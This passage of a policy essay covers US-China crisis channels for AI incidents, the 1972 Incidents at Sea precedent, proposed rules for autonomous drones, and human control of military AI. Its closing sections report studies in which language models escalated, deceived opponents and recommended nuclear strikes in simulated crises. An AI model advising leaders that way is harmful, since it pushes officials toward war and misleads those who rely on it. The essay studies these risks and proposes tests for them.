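Others in China expect little to change. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year, but told The Straits Times that such meetings would not alter Washington's decision to compete with China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to keep Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Analysts expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own, and Trump may find it harder to keep his promises now that the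 Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so a channel that officials build inside the trade talks could face its first political test within weeks.

American skeptics like Campbell have good evidence that Beijing may not answer a hotline call. Their case is weaker against written notices between technical desks, which the two countries have never seriously tried for AI. The history of the AI talks also suggests that China is not always the party that withdraws. The Geneva channel ended with a change of government in Washington, and in 2026 Beijing announced the new dialogue months before the White House did. To last, a channel has to survive American elections as well as Chinese anger.

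### Private operators and machine speed

Kosygin and Johnson each commanded the forces they wrote about on the hotline. When an AI agent causes an incident, the records usually belong to a company, and the official on the line has to ask that company what happened before saying anything useful. If the agent runs on a downloaded copy of a Chinese open-weight model, even the developer may have no records. Beijing could then truthfully say that it knows nothing about the incident, but Washington would have little reason to be satisfied with that answer.

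Connecting the companies to the channel would be a partial remedy. Each large developer could give its government a contact on duty at all hours, and the two governments could include those contacts in their tests. Once a month, an American officer might send Beijing an invented network address and ask which company uses it. The Chinese side would see how long its developers took to reply, and the two sides could then switch roles. This would cost very little and reveal almost nothing about anyone's models.

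The state that sends a notice may also be unsure who was responsible. Radar can show where a missile came from, and the army that launched it knows it did. But both governments may be able to trace an AI intrusion only to the same rented server in a third country. The agreed form would therefore have to let the sender leave the cause blank, and the recipient would have to accept this without treating it as evasion.

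Even a very good channel would be slower than an AI agent. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the break-in of 11 to 13 July, or about four a minute on average. If an officer needs an hour to find the right person in the other capital, an agent working at that pace would take about 240 more steps. Only the victim's defences, or a developer who can switch the agent off, could stop it in that time. The two governments could help by having computers exchange network addresses automatically while the officers are being connected.

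Retaliation usually takes longer than the intrusion. Officials have to settle on a suspect, choose a target and obtain approval, which can take days. A message about the agent can still reach them while they are deciding.

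## Rules for military AI that keep encounters from escalating

Two armed drones that meet at sea can open fire before officials in the two capitals can contact each other. Agreed rules of conduct make behaviour predictable without communication during each encounter, whereas a message can only explain an event that has already begun. For example, if two navies have agreed that boats meeting head-on will both turn right, a right turn alarms nobody, and a left turn immediately shows that something is wrong.

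### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other on purpose, and each side's aircraft practised attacks on the other's ships. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, recounts that on 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks that March. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two sides signed an agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

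Under the agreement, ships must keep clear of each other, and surveillance ships must stay at a safe distance. Neither side may simulate an attack, which includes aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other's ships (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*). A mock attack looks the same as a real one until the first shot, so a captain under mock attack may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. The agreement also bans shining lights onto a ship's bridge and performing aerobatics above the ship.

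Ships use international signals to announce their manoeuvres. In the agreement's first year, the two navies added signals of their own, so a captain could explain a turn without speaking the other navy's language. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement sets no minimum distances, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States also insisted that it contain no rules for encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Requiring submarines to signal their turns would be impractical for a navy that relies on keeping them hidden.

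Delegations met privately every year, alternating between the two capitals, to review recent incidents. Another U.S. Naval Institute article describes papers stamped "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" and a Soviet admiral who admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him, which would have been much harder to do in public.

The reviews continued when relations were poor. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a ship sent to watch an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the Americans went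 to Moscow. Their Soviet counterparts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

### The evidence that it worked

Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The drop alone doesn't prove much, because the same summit improved relations generally, which could also have reduced harassment.

Later evidence is more persuasive. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. In 1985, after years of bad relations, Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. If friendlier relations had been the only cause of the decline, incidents should have become common again by then.

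Lehman, defending his own navy's agreement in 1983, also said that the reviews had changed behaviour on both sides. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

The best-known failure came in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. The two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there, so better signals would not have helped.

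### The US-China agreement of 1998

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of its title because they sounded too much like the Cold War. The two countries have since added most of what the American and Soviet navies had, but with weaker results:

| | United States and Soviet Union, from 1972 | United States and China, from 1998 |
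|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour | In the original agreement | Detailed rules added in 2014 and 2015 |
| Signals | Agreed in the first year | A regional code proposed in 2000 and reaffirmed in 2014 |
| Level | Signed on behalf of the two governments | Signed by the defence ministries |
| Meetings | Yearly, with a six-month delay in 1985 | Suspended after August 2022, resumed in April 2024 |
| Complaints | Mostly private | Often public, with video |
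| Right to operate near the other's coast | Broadly shared view | Open disagreement |

In March 2001 a Chinese frigate ordered an American survey ship, the Bowditch, out of the Yellow Sea. The mid-air collision near Hainan followed a week later. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded the American surveillance ship Impeccable. Pedrozo writes that two cargo ships tried to snag the cable the Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency stop.

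The most important difference from 1972 is that the two sides disagree about what foreign militaries may do off a country's coast. The United States treats the waters between 12 and 200 nautical miles from a coast as open to foreign military ships, while China says that American surveillance there threatens its security. The Soviet Union wanted to sail and spy freely off foreign coasts, so its captains had a reason to respect the rules. A Chinese captain who drives away an American ship may be doing what Beijing wants. Admiral Samuel Paparo, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute article, believes that Chinese crews have "been directed to be more aggressive".

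Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, argued against copying the 1972 agreement. He thought it would give China's navy undeserved prestige, since in 2012 the United States had 11 aircraft carriers and China had none in service. China's later carriers have weakened that argument. He also pointed out that most interference between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered. A government could use the same gap by moving a drone from its navy to its coast guard, so new rules should apply to the vessel regardless of who operates it.

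Nobody knows how many incidents would have happened without the 1998 agreement, so the record does not show that it was useless. The agreement is also in use again after being suspended. The Star's *US and China hold ‘candid’ maritime military safety talks in Hawaii* (2026) reports that officers met again in June. The American statement was about unsafe encounters, while the Chinese navy also used its statement to oppose close-in reconnaissance.

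### Extending the rules to autonomous systems

*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave when they meet, mainly at sea and in the air. States would also share information about where they plan to use such systems, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline.

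Horowitz and Scharre compare these machines to warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack an enemy) in past centuries. Governments could not direct such ships once they had sailed, so European states made rules about which vessels the ships could attack and how they had to identify themselves. The comparison is apt, but a machine follows its instructions even where they no longer make sense, while a human captain could understand an order such as "defend our claim, but don't start a war".

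The best argument for the proposal is that a rival can see whether a boat obeys a rule without inspecting its software. Horowitz and Scharre also want rules that each side benefits from following. For example, if every autonomous boat fires only when fired upon, two such boats will never start a fight as long as their sensors work. But a sensor could mistake something harmless for a shot. Under the regional naval code, crews fire coloured flares as signals, according to Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*, and software would have to distinguish those flares from an attack.

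They also suggest marking each machine to show how autonomous it is, and keeping machines out of some areas. Markings could mislead, since "levels of autonomy" are hard to define and a machine may switch between modes. Governments would find it hardest to agree on closed areas in disputed waters, where keeping drones away might look like giving up a claim.

Some Chinese officers may be open to the idea. Horowitz and Scharre cite a 2020 article in which Senior Colonel Zhou Bo called for US-China confidence-building measures, including on military AI, and drew on the 1972 agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* renews the proposal and suggests building on the existing maritime talks. Godek and Elmgren also want to use those talks to discuss military AI "in the physical world".

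Few people have worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop linked to a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the idea. One participant believed that more hours went into confidence-building for autonomous systems at the workshop than in all previous work on the subject.

### Two drones meet at sea

Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol drone are sailing towards each other at 20 knots each. They close at 40 knots, so from four nautical miles apart they have six minutes, and from one mile they have 90 seconds. An agreement could require the following:

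| When | What each drone does | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Four miles apart | Broadcasts its country, that it has no crew, and how to reach its operator | Whom to call |
| Two miles apart | Announces its course and turns right | Where it will pass |
| If it loses its link to the operator | Sends a distress code, locks its weapons and slows to a stop | It is acting on stored instructions |
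| Throughout | Keeps weapons and targeting radar pointed away | It is not preparing to fire |

One mile from the Chinese drone, the American drone turns left towards it without signalling. The Chinese commander on shore calls the American operator, but if the call takes five minutes, the drones will meet long before it ends. The Chinese drone therefore needs a stored instruction to turn away and hold its fire. The call can still prevent a second encounter. If the operator doesn't answer, the commander can go through his superiors to the Defense Telephone Link.

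In the meantime, he can infer from the broken rule that the turn was abnormal, which he could not have known if no rule restricted how drones turn. The distress code could help him judge whether the cause was a fault or a hostile order. Suppose he starts out thinking the two are equally likely. If 80% of faulty drones send the code and 20% of drones under hostile orders fake it, receiving the code raises the probability of a fault to 80%, and not receiving it lowers the probability to 20%. If hostile operators fake the code as often as faulty drones send it, it doesn't help him distinguish the two causes.

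The code is harder to exploit if a drone that sends it also has to stop with its weapons locked. A drone sent to harass another would then have to stop harassing it to use the code as an excuse. But a fault could also leave a drone unable to stop, so a commander should not treat every drone that keeps moving as hostile.

### A malfunction, an order or a bad instruction

A rival can't tell from rules of conduct why a machine broke them. A stray drone may have malfunctioned, or its operator may have ordered the approach and blamed a fault afterwards. The drone may also have followed its programming exactly, in a situation its programmers had not foreseen. The operator can then truthfully deny both a malfunction and a hostile order, but the rival will probably believe neither denial.

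A yearly review can sometimes find out whether wrong turns by drones were accidental when a commander can't. Suppose drones of one type turn the wrong way by accident in 1 encounter out of 500. If the faults were independent, three wrong turns in 20 encounters would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. But a bad software update could make every drone of that type turn the wrong way, so such a cluster doesn't prove that someone ordered the turns. The delegations could ask for a correction by a fixed date. If the wrong turns continued after that date, the claim that they were accidental would become much less believable.

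Rules also cannot settle who may sail where. A state may abandon them when breaking them brings a large military advantage, and Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. Prize law required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed the submarine to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. An agreement on drones is therefore best suited to peacetime patrols, where neither side gains much from a collision.

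### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments can also promise that people, rather than AI, will make the most dangerous decisions, as Biden and Xi did in Lima in November 2024 for the use of nuclear weapons.

The Lima commitment covers the decision to launch, but not the information used to make it. In June 1980, people remained in control, but a faulty chip caused a false warning of incoming missiles. An AI system could produce a similar warning without breaking the commitment.

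The promise was fairly easy to make because military leaders seem to want human control for their own reasons. Horowitz and Scharre quote Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, who in 2019 called a nuclear launch "the ultimate human decision". They argue that a state with such reasons can limit itself even if it can't verify what others do.

States have some incentive to break this promise. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because the systems reduce human control. But a system can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, so a state that broke the promise for this reason would have to reveal that it had.

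A rival can't see whether a warning system can trigger a launch order without a person's approval. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest requiring a crew on any nuclear delivery vehicle that can return to base, such as a bomber. This rule would cover much less than the Lima statement, since missiles have no crews, but it would be easier to check.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The understanding that followed the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026 appears to cover more than nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI, the administration's name for AI, should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

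The Chinese account is less specific than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* quotes nearly the same words from the Chinese summary. In these excerpts Xi proposes a general aim for AI, whereas Bessent describes a military agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but a Chinese official could truthfully say that the published Chinese wording contains no rule about military operations.

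Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear, because his first statement covers any military decision and his second covers only major actions. A drone that shoots down another drone kills nobody, so its owner might call the act minor, but it could start a war. A cyberattack on a power grid may need only a few operators but cause enormous damage. A usable definition of a major action would have to account for likely consequences as well as the size of the force.

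"Involved" could mean several things:

| What the person does | Could a drone fire within three seconds of detecting a threat? |
|---|---|
| Approves each shot | Almost never |
| Watches, and can stop the drone | Yes, if the person reacts too slowly |
| Approves the patrol in advance | Yes |
| Wrote the drone's instructions | Yes |

Even when an officer must approve each shot, the approval can become a formality. An officer who reviews 200 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may start approving whatever the system suggests.

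Outsiders could rarely observe whether a military was keeping humans in charge of its AI. If hundreds of drones changed targets together within a second, a rival could reasonably conclude that nobody had approved each change. A slower response would be weak evidence of human approval, because software can be programmed to wait. Records of who approved an attack would be better evidence, but they would expose how a military chooses its targets. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

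The commitment could also make a malfunction harder to explain. A government that has promised to involve a person in every major action can't easily say afterwards that a machine acted alone. Its rival would conclude that it had either ordered the action or broken the promise. The two governments would need to agree that a reported loss of control is not automatically a violation, or the promise would discourage them from reporting one honestly.

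### Language models in simulated crises

A person who approves an attack may be relying on advice from an AI system, and several experiments have examined what language models recommend in a crisis. In an early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, played national leaders or military decision-makers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated 14-day crisis in which the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to starting a conflict. All of them escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and most models took violent or nuclear actions, but rarely.

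Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* put newer models into simulated nuclear crises. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played more than 300 turns, reasoned about their opponents' thinking and deceived them. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. The games were played only in English, and the later paper asks whether associations specific to another language, such as Japanese, could make models more restrained.

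The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested AI models on choices about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that, across 66,473 data points, Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. In a follow-up with seven American and Chinese models, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios, and DeepSeek and Qwen each threatened to use them about 20% of the time.

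CSIS presents this mainly as a problem with Chinese models. The nuclear results support that, but in the first benchmark Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory as Qwen2, and DeepSeek ranked below them. Some models were also more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, France or Britain than when advising Russia or China, so American officials have reason to test their own models too. The first benchmark tested models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

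The results in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) are far less alarming than those from Payne's games. Models faced three geopolitical scenarios in English and could negotiate, match the other side's move or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 valid decisions. The difference may come from the models, the scenarios, the available choices or the length of play, so a single escalation rate for "AI" would mean very little.

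### From a simulated crisis to a real one

These experiments show what a model does with a particular prompt and set of options, which is useful to a ministry that plans to consult the same model in a similar way. They can't show how often a state would go to war, because real officials get advice from many people and would be risking their own lives, and because a model may treat the crisis as a game in which a nuclear strike is an ordinary move.

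The effect on a state depends on how often officials follow the model's advice, which none of these experiments measured. Suppose a model recommends escalation in 45% of decisions where human advisers would do so in 25%, and officials follow one in ten of the extra recommendations. They would then escalate in two more decisions out of every 100. In a crisis with ten such decisions, the chance of at least one extra escalation would be 18%.

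Comparing models with people helps put the rates in context. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave US-China crisis scenarios to models and to national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. Human experts in such an exercise also know the war isn't real, so this comparison is fairer than one between a model and a president.

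CSIS proposes that both governments test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before they use it. The tests would check for bias towards escalation or particular countries, false claims under uncertainty, and vulnerability to manipulation, and whether the system leaves people able to decide for themselves. Neither government would have to share model weights, source code or classified data. But a rival couldn't confirm that the tested model was the one in use, and a government that published its results would reveal how its advisers' software tends to respond to pressure. Shared tests on open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, would avoid both problems.

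Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much escalation is too much. A model that never recommends a forceful response would give poor advice to a country under attack, and the two governments would not agree on the correct answer in a scenario about Taiwan. They could, however, agree on a test for national bias without agreeing on which country was right. Testers would give a model the same crisis twice, with the countries' names swapped, and measure how often its advice changed.
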